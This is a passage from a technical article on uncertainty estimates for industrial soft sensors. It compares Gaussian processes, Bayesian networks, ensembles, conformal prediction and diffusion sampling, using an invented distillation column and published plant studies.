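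The formula for the variance does not include the recorded results $\mathbf{y}$. *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016), which applies the method to molecular simulation, concludes that the variance is just a measure of distance from the training points. Two samples at the same load give the same variance whether they agree or differ by a whole point, unless the engineers refit the settings. The paper also warns that setting the noise too low produces a tiny variance near the records that reflects only overfitting. In the example, cutting the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the standard deviation at the record from 0.10 to 0.01.

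### Where the settings come from

Engineers usually choose the length scale, prior variance and noise by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded results as a whole:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^{\top}\mathbf{C}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}) - \tfrac12\log|\mathbf{C}| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi, \qquad \mathbf{C}=\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}.$$

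The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises flexibility. With one record, $\mathbf{C}$ is the single number 1.01 whatever the length scale, so a length scale of 1 cannot be distinguished from 10. A second record makes this possible. Suppose $y_1$ is +1 and a sample three units away gives −1. Under a length scale of 10, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a difference of 2 is six standard deviations from zero. Under a length scale of 1, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the difference is unremarkable. A plant seldom has samples from outside its usual range, so its engineers must estimate the length scale from records within that range and assume that it holds outside it.

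The prior variance has a similar problem. Suppose the column's engineers give the Gaussian process a short length scale and a prior that matches the recorded impurities, with a mean of 0.83% and a standard deviation of 0.30 points. At a load of 2, the estimate has returned to the prior mean and the 95% interval is as wide as it can get, from 0.25% to 1.42%. The true impurity is 4.5%, but the whole interval is within the customer's limit.

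A straight-line prior mean does not solve this. If the prior standard deviation is set to the line's typical error of 0.075 percentage points, the interval becomes 2.19% to 2.48%. Maximising the marginal likelihood would probably give a larger variance and a longer length scale for such a smooth curve, but there would be no high-load samples to confirm either value.

The interval is wrong at a load of 2, but it is many times wider there than anywhere in the records, so engineers can still use the variance as a warning. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026), a study of soft sensing on a semiconductor line, converts the standard deviation into trust tiers for engineers. It also compares predictions for production runs that are partly in the training data with predictions for runs left out entirely. The gap between the two indicates variation between runs.

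### Too many inputs

Giving each input its own length scale quickly increases the number of settings. In *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements*, Espinel-Ríos and Duan (2026) built a Gaussian process soft sensor for glucose, a common feed in fermentation. Their instrument sweeps the voltage on a gold electrode and records the current at 400 points, or channels. Each channel had its own length scale and its own slope in the prior mean, so a model with all the channels had about 800 settings. To fit these settings for concentrations up to 75 g/L, they had five repeat measurements at each of 25 concentrations.

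The full model's RMSE was 0.28 g/L on the data used for fitting and 15.70 g/L on seven concentrations left out of the fitting. A model with 42 channels had errors of 0.39 and 1.84 g/L, respectively. Espinel-Ríos and Duan chose those channels automatically by scoring each for its correlation with glucose and its signal-to-noise ratio, then testing combinations of the best regions on validation data. Over the widest range, up to 350 g/L, selection cut the test error from 101.66 to 9.98 g/L.

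A small error on the fitted data therefore does not protect a Gaussian process either. Espinel-Ríos and Duan plotted one standard deviation around each estimate, excluding measurement noise, and did not report coverage. Their samples were clean laboratory solutions, and they say a sensor for real fermentation broth needs further work.

### Separating a steady miss from random scatter

A plant can keep its linear soft sensor and model the sensor's errors with a Gaussian process. The usual interval for a linear model assumes that the errors average zero at every input, but in the invented column the model underestimates impurity by 0.17 points whenever the load is 1. Treating that consistent error as random scatter makes the interval wider than necessary and leaves it centred on the wrong value.

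Eskildsen, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) addressed this for partial least squares in *Observation-Specific Uncertainty Modeling for Latent-Variable Regression in High-Dimensional Analytical Data*. They measured the Raman spectra (patterns of scattered laser light) of fructose solutions that also contained sucrose, which distorts the reading. They fitted the linear model to 150 spectra and calculated its errors on another 375. One Gaussian process learned the expected error for each region of the model's two compressed inputs, and its variance represented model uncertainty. A second Gaussian process learned how much random scatter remained.

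The linear model underestimated fructose when fructose was low and sucrose was high, and the pattern reversed at high fructose levels. On 2,775 test spectra, the predicted error distributions agreed closely with the actual ones, including for 12 mixtures that were not in the training data. Correcting for the expected error reduced the mean squared error. Model uncertainty was small throughout and grew only modestly towards the edges of the data, so most of the remaining variance was noise. Such low model uncertainty is expected from a laboratory grid that covers the range evenly, which plant records rarely do.

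On the column, the same method would learn from laboratory results to add 0.17 points to the line's prediction at a load of 1. Far above that load, the correction would return to zero, so the prediction at a load of 2 would be the line's 2.33%.

### Computing cost and combinations of smaller models

An exact Gaussian process needs the covariance of every pair of records. For $n$ records, the standard calculation takes work proportional to $n^3$, so twice as many records take eight times as long. This hardly matters for most soft sensors. Three laboratory results a day make about 1,100 records a year, and any office computer can handle the resulting covariance matrix of 1.2 million entries. An on-line analyser that supplies a result every minute produces 525,600 records a year, and the matrix then takes up about two terabytes.

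Engineers can summarise the records with a smaller set of representative points, or fit separate models to parts of the data. Separate models also suit a plant that makes several grades, because each can have its own length scale, but they are difficult to combine.

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a Multi-Model Strategy Based Soft Sensor*, fitted one Gaussian process to each of five principal components of the process variables and combined their estimates, weighted by their variances. They trained the combined model on seven simulated penicillin batches and tested it on three. Compared with a single Gaussian process, it reduced the RMSE for biomass concentration from 0.72 to 0.46 g/L, from 0.59 to 0.31 g/L and from 0.50 to 0.29 g/L in the three test batches.

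The average confidence interval also shrank, for example from 1.56 to 1.09 in the first batch, which Mei and colleagues interpret as higher reliability. But narrow intervals alone don't show reliability, and they did not check coverage, meaning how often the true values fall inside the intervals. Their plotted intervals extend two standard deviations either side of the estimate. If 1.09 is half of that range, the standard deviation is 0.54, which agrees reasonably well with the RMSE of 0.46. If it is the full range, the standard deviation is 0.27 and the intervals are much too narrow.

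Combining models as if their errors were independent can create false confidence. Suppose five models are all far from their data, and each has reverted to the same prior mean with a standard deviation of 1. All five miss the truth by the same amount, so their average also has a standard deviation of 1. Treating their errors as independent would wrongly reduce it to $1/\sqrt5 = 0.45$.

### Bayesian networks: many plausible weights

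A Bayesian neural network keeps many settings of its weights instead of one. Bayes' rule assigns each setting $\theta$ a probability given the records $D$, called the posterior, and the prediction averages over all settings:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta), \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before any data are seen. In practice, the computer draws $n$ weight settings from the posterior and averages their predictions. If the network also outputs a variance for each setting, the average covers both noise and model uncertainty.

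The column's heater failure shows what this averaging can achieve. In the records, temperature $t$ always equals load $x$, and the model is $0.333 + w_1x + w_2t$. With 90 samples, an error standard deviation of 0.075 points, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight, the records determine the sum $w_1+w_2$ as 1, to within about 0.014, but contain no information about the difference $w_1-w_2$. The posterior is a long, thin ridge along which the two weights add up to about 1.

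In ordinary operation, with both readings at 0.9, every pair on the ridge gives nearly the same estimate. When the heater fails and $t$ drops to 0.3, their estimates differ widely, and the 95% interval runs from 0.09% to 1.78%. That interval contains the true value of 1.31%, whereas a single model with a ±0.15 margin around 0.93% would exclude it.

This width comes almost entirely from the prior. If the prior standard deviation for each weight were 0.1 instead of 1, the interval would be 0.76% to 1.10% and would exclude the true value. The records can't be used to tell which prior is right, because none of them contains information about the difference between the weights.

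Averaging also covers only the models the builder allowed. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) notes that Bayesian model averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates and gradually selects the best one. If all the candidates for the column are straight lines in load, the model uncertainty vanishes as samples accumulate, just as the textbook interval for a fitted line narrowed around a wrong estimate.

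### How the approximations lose the doubt

Even a small network has hundreds of weights, and the integral over them has no exact solution. Ma and colleagues argue that the usual approximations cover too little of the posterior. The two-weight column model is simple enough to calculate exactly, so it can show how the approximations miss part of the posterior.

Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight. It fits these distributions by minimising a mismatch measure that heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none. Independent distributions cannot follow a slanting ridge in the posterior, so the approximation shrinks to fit within the ridge's width. Each weight ends up with a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with about 0.7 in the true posterior. During the heater failure, the 95% interval is 0.78%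 to 1.08%, which excludes the true impurity.

Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this switching on during use, runs the same input through the network many times and takes the spread of the answers as model uncertainty. *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026), a study of bearing wear, interprets each run as a draw of weights from an approximate posterior. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) cautions that the method is not exact Bayesian inference and that the number of runs limits its accuracy, so the paper calibrates the method's output afterwards.

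More runs would not fix the column model. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and dropout switches off each input with probability 0.1 and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. The standard deviation of the estimate is then a third of $\sqrt{(0.5x)^2+(0.5t)^2}$, so it depends on the size of the readings and not on how similar they are to the training data.

| Method | Standard deviation from the weights, ordinary operation ($x=0.9$, $t=0.9$) | Heater failure ($x=0.9$, $t=0.3$) |
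|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian average | 0.012 | 0.42 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Dropout, probability 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Both approximations give a smaller standard deviation for the failure than for ordinary operation. The effect will vary in a real network, which has many more weights and applies dropout to its hidden units, but neither method guarantees a wider interval for an unfamiliar combination of inputs.

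Langevin sampling adds random noise to each ordinary training step, so that the weights move through the plausible settings. With enough time it would cover the whole posterior, but it can be very slow. The column's ridge is about 100 times as long as it is wide. Steps must be about as small as the width, so a random walk needs on the order of 10,000 of them to travel the length. If the engineer stops early, the samples all come from one part of the ridge and agree too closely.

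Stein variational methods update several copies of a model at once, pulling each towards a good fit while a repulsion term keeps them apart. Ma and colleagues report that the repulsion works poorly when the model has many weights, so the copies bunch together or miss some plausible weight settings.

How well each approximation works depends on the task. In tests by Ma and colleagues, mean-field inference was better calibrated than Langevin sampling on a linear penicillin sensor but worse on a neural network for the ammonia plant. Deep ensembles, which train several networks separately, avoid explicit posterior calculations.

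### What happened in soft-sensor experiments

In one of the most detailed comparisons, *Integrating Autoencoder and Heteroscedastic Noise Neural Networks*, Kay, Kay and colleagues (2022) used factory data to estimate the final viscosity of batches of a consumer product, because a batch outside the limits must be thrown away. The researchers trained on 30 batches and tested on 16 later ones from the same line and 11 from a similar process that makes a different variant.

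After selecting the relevant sensors and times, Kay and colleagues still had 2,400 readings per batch. They compressed these to either 16 or 4 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that passes its inputs through a narrow middle layer and learns to rebuild them. Three models then estimated viscosity from the compressed data: a variance network, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network trained by a variational method. Kay and colleagues measured coverage as the share of results within three standard deviations, which should be 99.7% for a normal distribution, and accepted anything above 80%.

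| Model | Compressed inputs | Same line: average error | Same line: coverage | New variant: average error | New variant: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance network | 16 | 11.3% | 100% | 15.5% | 100% |
| Variance network | 4 | 8.3% | 100% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Gaussian process | 16 | about 29,000% | 0% | about 1,600% | 0% |
| Gaussian process | 4 | 10.5% | 94% | 10.3% | 100% |
| Bayesian network | 16 | 10.3% | 56% | 17.6% | 18% |
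| Bayesian network | 4 | 12.3% | 6% | 10.0% | 18% |

Excluding one outlying batch, the Gaussian process with 16 inputs had done well in cross-validation on the training batches, with an error of about 9% and 94% coverage. Kay and colleagues found that the new batches were far from the training batches in the compressed data. At that distance, a Gaussian process should give a wide interval and an estimate near its prior mean, which would miss by about 100% at worst. Errors of 29,000% suggest that the fitted settings made the model extrapolate wildly, much as an excessive length scale would. The failure is obvious from the estimate, but the stated uncertainty did not reveal it.

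The Bayesian network was overconfident for a simpler reason. Its predicted standard deviation averaged between 0.7% and 2.9% of the estimate, while the viscosity measurements have an error of at least 8%. With noise that large, a band of ±2.1%, the narrowest in the test, would contain only about a fifth of the measurements even if the estimates were perfect. The predicted standard deviation probably reflected uncertainty in the network's weights but not measurement noise, so the comparison is a weak test of Bayesian averaging. A fairer test would have added a variance output to the same network.

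The variance network's perfect coverage is also less impressive than it seems, because the three-standard-deviation band is so wide that it hid poor coverage for the new variant. With 16 inputs, 88% of the results from the same line were within two standard deviations, but only 6 of the 11 results for the new variant (55%) were. If the intervals were correct and the batches independent, the probability of coverage that poor would be less than 1 in 10,000.

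A low average error is little evidence here that a model can tell a good batch from a bad one. With four inputs, all three models gave nearly the same estimate for every batch of the new variant. Because the plant aims for the same viscosity every time, a model that guesses the usual value will have a small error.

In *Uncertainty-aware soft sensor using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, Lee, Bae and Kim (2021) applied Bayesian training to a recurrent network to address unexpected situations and noisy inputs. They report more reliable uncertainty estimates than a standard soft sensor gives, and prediction intervals without losing accuracy. Such intervals help with unexpected inputs only if they widen when a reading is wrong.

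In the master's thesis *Validating Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensors For Industry 4.0*, Mohammad (2022) tested two soft sensors by deliberately corrupting their inputs. Both were Bayesian convolutional networks, which look for short patterns in time. One estimated a steam valve position in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, and the other estimated a part's position in a milling machine. On clean test data, the networks' 95% intervals contained 95.7% of the true values for the chemical plant and 96.5% for the milling machine.

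Mohammad then corrupted one input at a time with drift, a constant offset, a frozen value or extra noise, over 5% to 25% of the test data. This produced 72,000 data sets across 18 inputs. For one chemical-plant input, the median uncertainty rose steadily from near 0 to 18 as more of the data drifted. For a milling-machine input, it rose only to 0.04. For the spindle voltage, the median did not rise with drift, although plots of individual runs showed wider intervals in the faulty stretch.

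An offset fault produced the clearest high-confidence error. The estimates were wrong for about 100 consecutive observations, but the uncertainty spiked only once. An operator without the true values could not have told that stretch from normal operation. The same type of soft sensor had passed its coverage test on clean data.

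## What do ensembles and conformal prediction add?

A Bayesian neural network has to approximate a distribution over all its weights, and in the column's heater failure two common approximations lost nearly all the uncertainty. Ensembles and conformal prediction avoid that calculation. An ensemble trains several models and treats their disagreement as model uncertainty. Conformal prediction takes any trained model and sets the width of its prediction intervals from the model's errors on data kept out of training.

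### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The method trains about five networks, each with one output for the estimate and one for its noise variance. All of them train on the full data set, but they end up with different weights because their random starting weights and the order of the records differ. These are the only differences in how they are trained. The networks have to give similar estimates where there are many records, but their estimates can differ elsewhere.

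The ensemble's estimate is the average of its members' estimates. Its total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the members' estimates, as in the earlier rule for several models.

Suppose five networks estimate the column's impurity, and each states a noise standard deviation of 0.05 points.

| Members' estimates (%) | Average | Noise variance | Variance of estimates | Total standard deviation | 95% interval |
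|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18, 1.19, 1.20, 1.21, 1.22 | 1.20% | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.052 | 1.10% to 1.30% |
| 1.1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 | 1.70% | 0.0025 | 0.188 | 0.44 | 0.84% to 2.56% |

In the second case, any one of the networks alone would have given an interval of ±0.10 around its own estimate, and an operator would not have known that the other four disagreed. Five members give only a rough measure of disagreement, so the 0.44 could easily be off by a third.

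Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the method on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. Networks that estimated their own noise gave better intervals than plain networks, and combining several networks helped most in regions far from the data. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks. It adds that the advantage narrows when the single networks are properly calibrated.

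### When all the members are wrong

Ensemble members share training data, inputs and design, so they can also share an error. Suppose five ReLU networks all match the column's curve up to a load of 1 and then continue in straight lines with slopes between 1.95 and 2.05. At a load of 2, their estimates run from 3.45% to 3.55%. With the same noise as before, the total standard deviation is 0.06 points and the 95% interval is 3.38% to 3.62%, well below the true impurity of 4.5%.

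Missing inputs have the same effect. In the simulated methane plant, the network had no input for feed composition and overestimated purity by 15 points when the composition changed. An ensemble of five such networks would also have missed the change, because none of them would have had that input.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain why the stated variances go wrong in such cases. When a model's estimates are consistently off, the noise output learns the whole error and so overstates the noise. The disagreement between members stays small because they all make the same mistake. For example, the column's records contain no noise, but a noise output trained alongside a straight line fitted to them would give a standard deviation of about 0.075 points, which is entirely the line's own error.

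Jiménez and colleagues also show that a deep ensemble measures only the variation caused by randomness in training. They trained ten networks on each of 20 data sets from the same artificial process to measure how much the estimates vary with the data as well as with training. An ordinary ten-member ensemble, trained on one data set, understated this total variation. They advise treating such estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds and checking separately for consistent errors.

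The problem also occurs with real networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process data about connected objects, such as road sensors. Independently trained ensemble members made very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors had grown.

An engineer can make the members differ more by training them on different data. In bagging, each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the records, so it sees about 63% of the distinct records. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. Bagging is more useful for models such as linear regression, where every starting point leads to the same fit and the members of a plain ensemble would all agree. For the column, straight lines fitted to bagged sets of 90 records would differ by about 0.05 points at a load of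 2, but all of them would be about 2.2 points too low.

A random forest bags regression trees and restricts each split to a random subset of the inputs, so that the trees differ more. But above a load of 1, every tree would still predict that the product is within the customer's limit, because no tree can predict an impurity higher than the highest one recorded.

### Recalibrating on held-out data

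Ensembles and Bayesian networks can give intervals that are too narrow even in familiar conditions. Recalibration corrects this after training. It uses laboratory results that the model has not been fitted to, because errors on the training data would be too small to set the right interval width.

Kuleshov and colleagues proposed the usual method, which estimates the actual coverage for each stated probability. In the earlier example, intervals stated at 80% and 90% contained 70% and 81% of the results. Interpolating between them suggests that intervals stated at 89% would contain about 80%, so the software shows the 89% interval when an operator asks for an 80% one.

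Recalibration applies the same rule to every interval, so a model that gives a narrower interval for an unfamiliar load than for a familiar one will still do so afterwards.

In *CSVE*, a study from the process engineering conference ESCAPE 34, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) recalibrated four probabilistic soft sensors for a blast furnace at the Chinese steelmaker Baosteel. Conditions inside the furnace prevent direct measurement of the iron's quality, so the plant uses the iron's silicon content as an indicator. High silicon suggests wasted energy, and low silicon suggests disrupted reactions.

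The data contained 10,000 samples of 105 process variables. The researchers used 64% for training, 16% for recalibration and 20% for testing. They did not shuffle the samples, because neighbouring ones are related. They took the recalibration data as three blocks from within the training period.

Recalibration brought the intervals closer to their stated probabilities. The table below shows the results after recalibration. Its third column gives the typical gap between stated and actual error within groups of predictions with similar stated uncertainty, the check that Levi and colleagues recommend.

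| Method | ECE | Gap within groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.011 | 10% | 0.079 |
| Stein variational ensemble | 0.024 | 10% | 0.059 |
| Bagging | 0.038 | 24% | 0.070 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 0.043 | 21% | 0.071 |

Dropout had the best ECE but the least accurate estimates. Its mean squared error was a third higher than that of the Stein ensemble, which the researchers developed. Bagging and the Bayesian network had fairly low ECEs, but their stated uncertainty still did a poor job of identifying bad estimates. The recalibration blocks came from the same period as the training data, so they probably resembled that data more closely than data from future operation would.

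### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no probabilistic model, so a plant can add it to a soft sensor that gives only point predictions. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the soft sensor to part of the records and then leave it unchanged.
2. Calculate the size of its error, $|y-\hat{y}|$, on each of $n$ other laboratory samples, called the calibration set.
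3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses the plant accepts. Call this error $q$.
4. Show every new estimate as $\hat{y} \pm q$.

For a 95% interval and 99 calibration samples, the position is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so $q$ is the 95th smallest error. At one laboratory sample every 8 hours, those 99 samples take 33 days to collect.

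The method works because of a simple ranking argument. If the new error is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with a probability of 95%. In general,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper bound requires that no two errors are equal. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, and for any distribution of errors. A bad model simply gets a wide interval. The one condition is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable.

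The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that the plant might have collected. With one particular set of 99 samples, the actual coverage is usually between 90% and 98%. With fewer than 19 samples, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so no finite 95% interval exists.

Second, it averages over easy and hard inputs. Split conformal prediction gives the invented column's straight line a margin of ±0.14 points, the same margin that missed every recorded case close to the customer's limit.

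### Wider intervals for harder cases

Conformal prediction can also use an ensemble's disagreement. The engineer divides each calibration error by the total standard deviation the ensemble gave for that case and takes the 95th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 2.6, the two estimates in the ensemble example become 1.20 ± 0.14 and 1.70 ± 1.1. The ensemble determines which intervals are wider, and the calibration data determine the overall scale. The interval is still too narrow outside the records if all the members share an error there.

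Another approach sets a separate interval width for each region of the inputs. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) does this for partial least squares by dividing each of the model's compressed inputs into ranges and taking the error quantiles within each range. With ten ranges of load, the column's interval would widen to about ±0.16 in the highest range, which would cover nearly all the cases that ±0.14 missed. But a finite 95% interval needs 19 samples in each range, or 190 in total, which is 63 days of laboratory work. A load of 1.15 would fall into the highest range and get the same ±0.16, though the error at that load is 0.34.

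A soft sensor at a tungsten plant uses the calibration samples most similar to the current one instead of fixed ranges. The plant concentrates its ore by froth flotation, in which the valuable mineral sticks to air bubbles. *Cross-Modal Interaction Fusion-Based Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Method* (2025) describes the sensor's neural network, which estimates the concentrate's grade from photographs of the froth, matched to laboratory results that arrive about once an hour.

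On about 180 test images, intervals based on similar samples contained 92.2% of the true values, against a target of 90%. A conformal method based on the network's own predicted quantiles gave intervals a fifth narrower, but they contained only 85.1%. The researchers tuned a width multiplier on the calibration samples, so the exact coverage guarantee no longer applies to the similar-sample intervals, although their coverage was good.

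Plain conformal intervals have also been useful in practice. Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Discovery in Large-Scale Batch Processes through Explainable Boosted Models* that split conformal intervals for industrial rubber mixing reached their 90% coverage target. The Merck study, *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, tested whether intervals help catch bad batches. It used about 1,200 batches of a chemical product made over five years, and a random forest that predicted quality from raw-material tests.

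Only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the control limits had a point prediction outside them. Flagging every batch whose 90% interval crossed a limit caught over 80% of these bad batches. It would also flag many good batches, because frequently retrained models in the same study had intervals about half as wide as the control range, and an interval that wide crosses a limit whenever the estimate is in the outer half of the range.

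The missed fifth of bad batches also shows that 90% coverage does not mean catching 90% of problems. Coverage was above target for ordinary batches and below it near the upper limit. The researchers think this is most likely because the extreme batches depend on something nobody measured.

To save data, they used a variant called CV+, which fits the model several times, leaving out a different part of the records each time, so that every batch has a held-out error. Its guarantee is weaker, at only about 80% coverage for a 90% interval, though actual coverage is usually close to 90%.

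### When the plant drifts

Catalyst ageing, drifting instruments and new feedstocks make later errors larger than those in the calibration set, so exchangeability fails. A control loop can break exchangeability even without drift, because the controller uses the estimate to choose the next load. The column's controller settled at a load of 1.167, where the calibration set had no samples.

The usual response is to update the intervals as new laboratory results arrive. A sliding window uses only the latest $n$ errors. Weighted conformal prediction keeps older errors but counts them less, for example by multiplying an error's weight by 0.99 for each newer result. According to the documentation of tsbootstrap, a time series library, the weighted version keeps the usual coverage guarantee minus a gap that grows with the amount of drift.

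Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), changes the target itself. After each result, it updates the miss rate $\alpha_t$ used to calculate the next interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.031, so the next interval aims for 96.9% coverage. Each hit raises it by 0.001, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

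Suppose the column moves to a load of 1.15 and stays there, so every estimate is 0.34 points too low. The calibration set has 99 errors, none above 0.17, and a prompt, exact laboratory result arrives every 8 hours.

| Version | Misses before the interval reaches the true value | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calibration set | Never reaches it | – |
| Latest 99 errors, equal weights | 5 | 40 |
| Latest 99 errors, weights falling by 1% per result | 3 | 24 |
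| Latest 99 errors, adaptive with $\gamma = 0.02$ | 2 | 16 |

Until then, the intervals are too narrow and give false confidence. If the load returns to normal after the fifth miss, the equally weighted window keeps all five large errors for about a month, and its intervals stay at ±0.34 although ±0.14 would be enough. A larger $\gamma$ makes the intervals adapt faster, but it also makes their width fluctuate in normal operation.

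Adaptive conformal inference has a guarantee that survives any kind of drift. Adding up the updates over $T$ results gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha T = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Once $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method gives an interval that includes every possible value. This interval cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. With the settings above, the number of misses above the target is at most $0.07/0.02 = 3.5$. A year of laboratory work produces 1,095 results, of which at most 58 could fall outside their intervals, compared with a target of 55.

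This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. All 58 misses could happen during upsets, and the method may reach its average by giving infinitely wide intervals when operators most need an estimate. The guarantee also applies only to the estimates that the laboratory checks, which is one in 480 if the soft sensor updates every minute.

*Nothing Conformal about Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2024) points out that the derivation does not use exchangeability, or even conformal prediction, and finds that the rule worked as well, and sometimes better, with simpler intervals that merely widen as the stated probability rises.

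### How late the feedback arrives

Diniz, Pinto and colleagues had the advantage of fast feedback when they added a sliding window to a linear soft sensor in *Enhancing Operational Safety with Conformal Prediction in Soft Sensors* (2025). The sensor, at a copper plant of the Brazilian mining company Vale, estimates the flow of ore on a conveyor from the motor's current, because the belt scale is further downstream and responds late. The data covered one day at one reading per second.

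With a 95% coverage target, a window of 40 errors gave 84.9% coverage and an average interval width of 244 tonnes per hour. A window of 100 gave 95.3% and 287 tonnes per hour. If the errors had been exchangeable, 40 would have been enough. The shortfall suggests that errors a few seconds apart resemble one another, so 40 of them cover too narrow a range of conditions. A window of 100 takes under two minutes to fill on this conveyor but would take 33 days with one laboratory result every 8 hours.

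Merck made batches less often, at three or four a week. Coverage fell after a supplier changed production sites, and rose towards 90% the more often the researchers refitted the random forest. Refitting every five batches, or roughly every ten days, worked best.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the effect of late results. If each result arrives $\tau$ samples after the estimate, the adaptive rule splits into $\tau$ separate sequences that take turns, each learning only from its own results. For the column, a one-day laboratory delay gives three sequences and raises the limit on excess misses from 3 to 10. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that delay can also cause overshoot, because the rule issues several intervals before the effect of its last correction can be observed.

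El Halabi and Brandt propose comparing the delay in results with the time over which errors stay similar. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors faded gradually, but less well when the process switched between distinct states. When a catalyst ages over months, a day-old result is still useful. A six-hour upset may be over before the first result arrives, in which case the interval widens only after the process has returned to normal.

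Some methods try to work without new reference measurements. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, estimates pollution from low-cost sensors and reweights old calibration errors to suit new conditions. The method assumes that the sensors' response to a given pollution level and weather does not change. When Choi created shifts in conditions artificially, the method improved coverage but produced longer intervals. On real data, coverage fell well short of the target when Choi calibrated on spring and tested on autumn, or calibrated on one year and tested on the next.

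## Can generative models report their own uncertainty?

Recalibration and conformal prediction both need laboratory results that the soft sensor has not trained on, and plants have few to spare. Some researchers hope to get sound intervals without setting any results aside by using generative models, which learn to produce new samples, such as images or text. For soft sensors, the samples can be network weights, estimates or extra training data.

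### Drawing weights with a diffusion process

A Bayesian neural network needs samples from the posterior, the distribution of weight settings that the records leave plausible. Ma and colleagues draw them with a method called DiffUQ. Each sample starts with all the soft sensor's weights at zero. Over a simulated time from 0 to 1, random noise moves the weights in small steps, and a second network, the control network, adds a push at every step:

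$$d\theta_t = u(t,\theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\gamma}\,dB_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at time $t$, $u$ is the push, $dB_t$ is the noise and $\gamma$ sets the noise's strength. The weights at time 1 are one finished sample. Without any push, the samples would follow a bell curve around zero whatever the records contained. Training looks for pushes that make them follow the posterior, by minimising

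$$E\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\|u(t,\theta_t)\|^2}{2\gamma}\,dt \;-\; \log\frac{p(D\mid\theta_1)\,p(\theta_1)}{N(\theta_1;\,0,\gamma)}\right].$$

The integral penalizes pushing the weights, and the logarithm rewards reaching weights that fit the records $D$ and the prior, relative to how often noise alone would reach them.

A soft sensor with a single weight shows how the two terms balance. Suppose the posterior is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, $\gamma$ is 1, and the push is a constant $c$. The cost is $c^2/2$ and the average reward is $c - \tfrac12$, so the cost minus the reward is $(c-1)^2/2$. This is lowest at $c=1$, where the samples match the posterior. Without the cost, a larger push would always improve the objective. The objective also works if the posterior is known only up to a constant factor, which is essential because nobody can calculate that factor for a neural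 network.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Set up the soft sensor with one network for the estimate and one for the noise variance, and give every weight a standard normal prior.
2. Simulate paths from zero in 25 steps, adding up the cost of the pushes.
3. Load the weights at the end of each path into the soft sensor and measure how well it fits a random batch of records, scaled up to represent all of them.
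4. Adjust the control network to lower the total, and repeat from step 2.
5. After training, simulate $n$ new paths in 100 finer steps. Average the $n$ resulting predictive distributions and take the interval from the average.

The objective bounds the same measure of mismatch that mean-field inference minimises, but the control network can produce far more complicated distributions than a separate bell curve for each weight. In two-dimensional tests on distributions shaped like a smiling face and a funnel, the diffusion sampler reproduced the whole shape, while mean-field inference, Langevin sampling and Stein sampling each missed parts of it.

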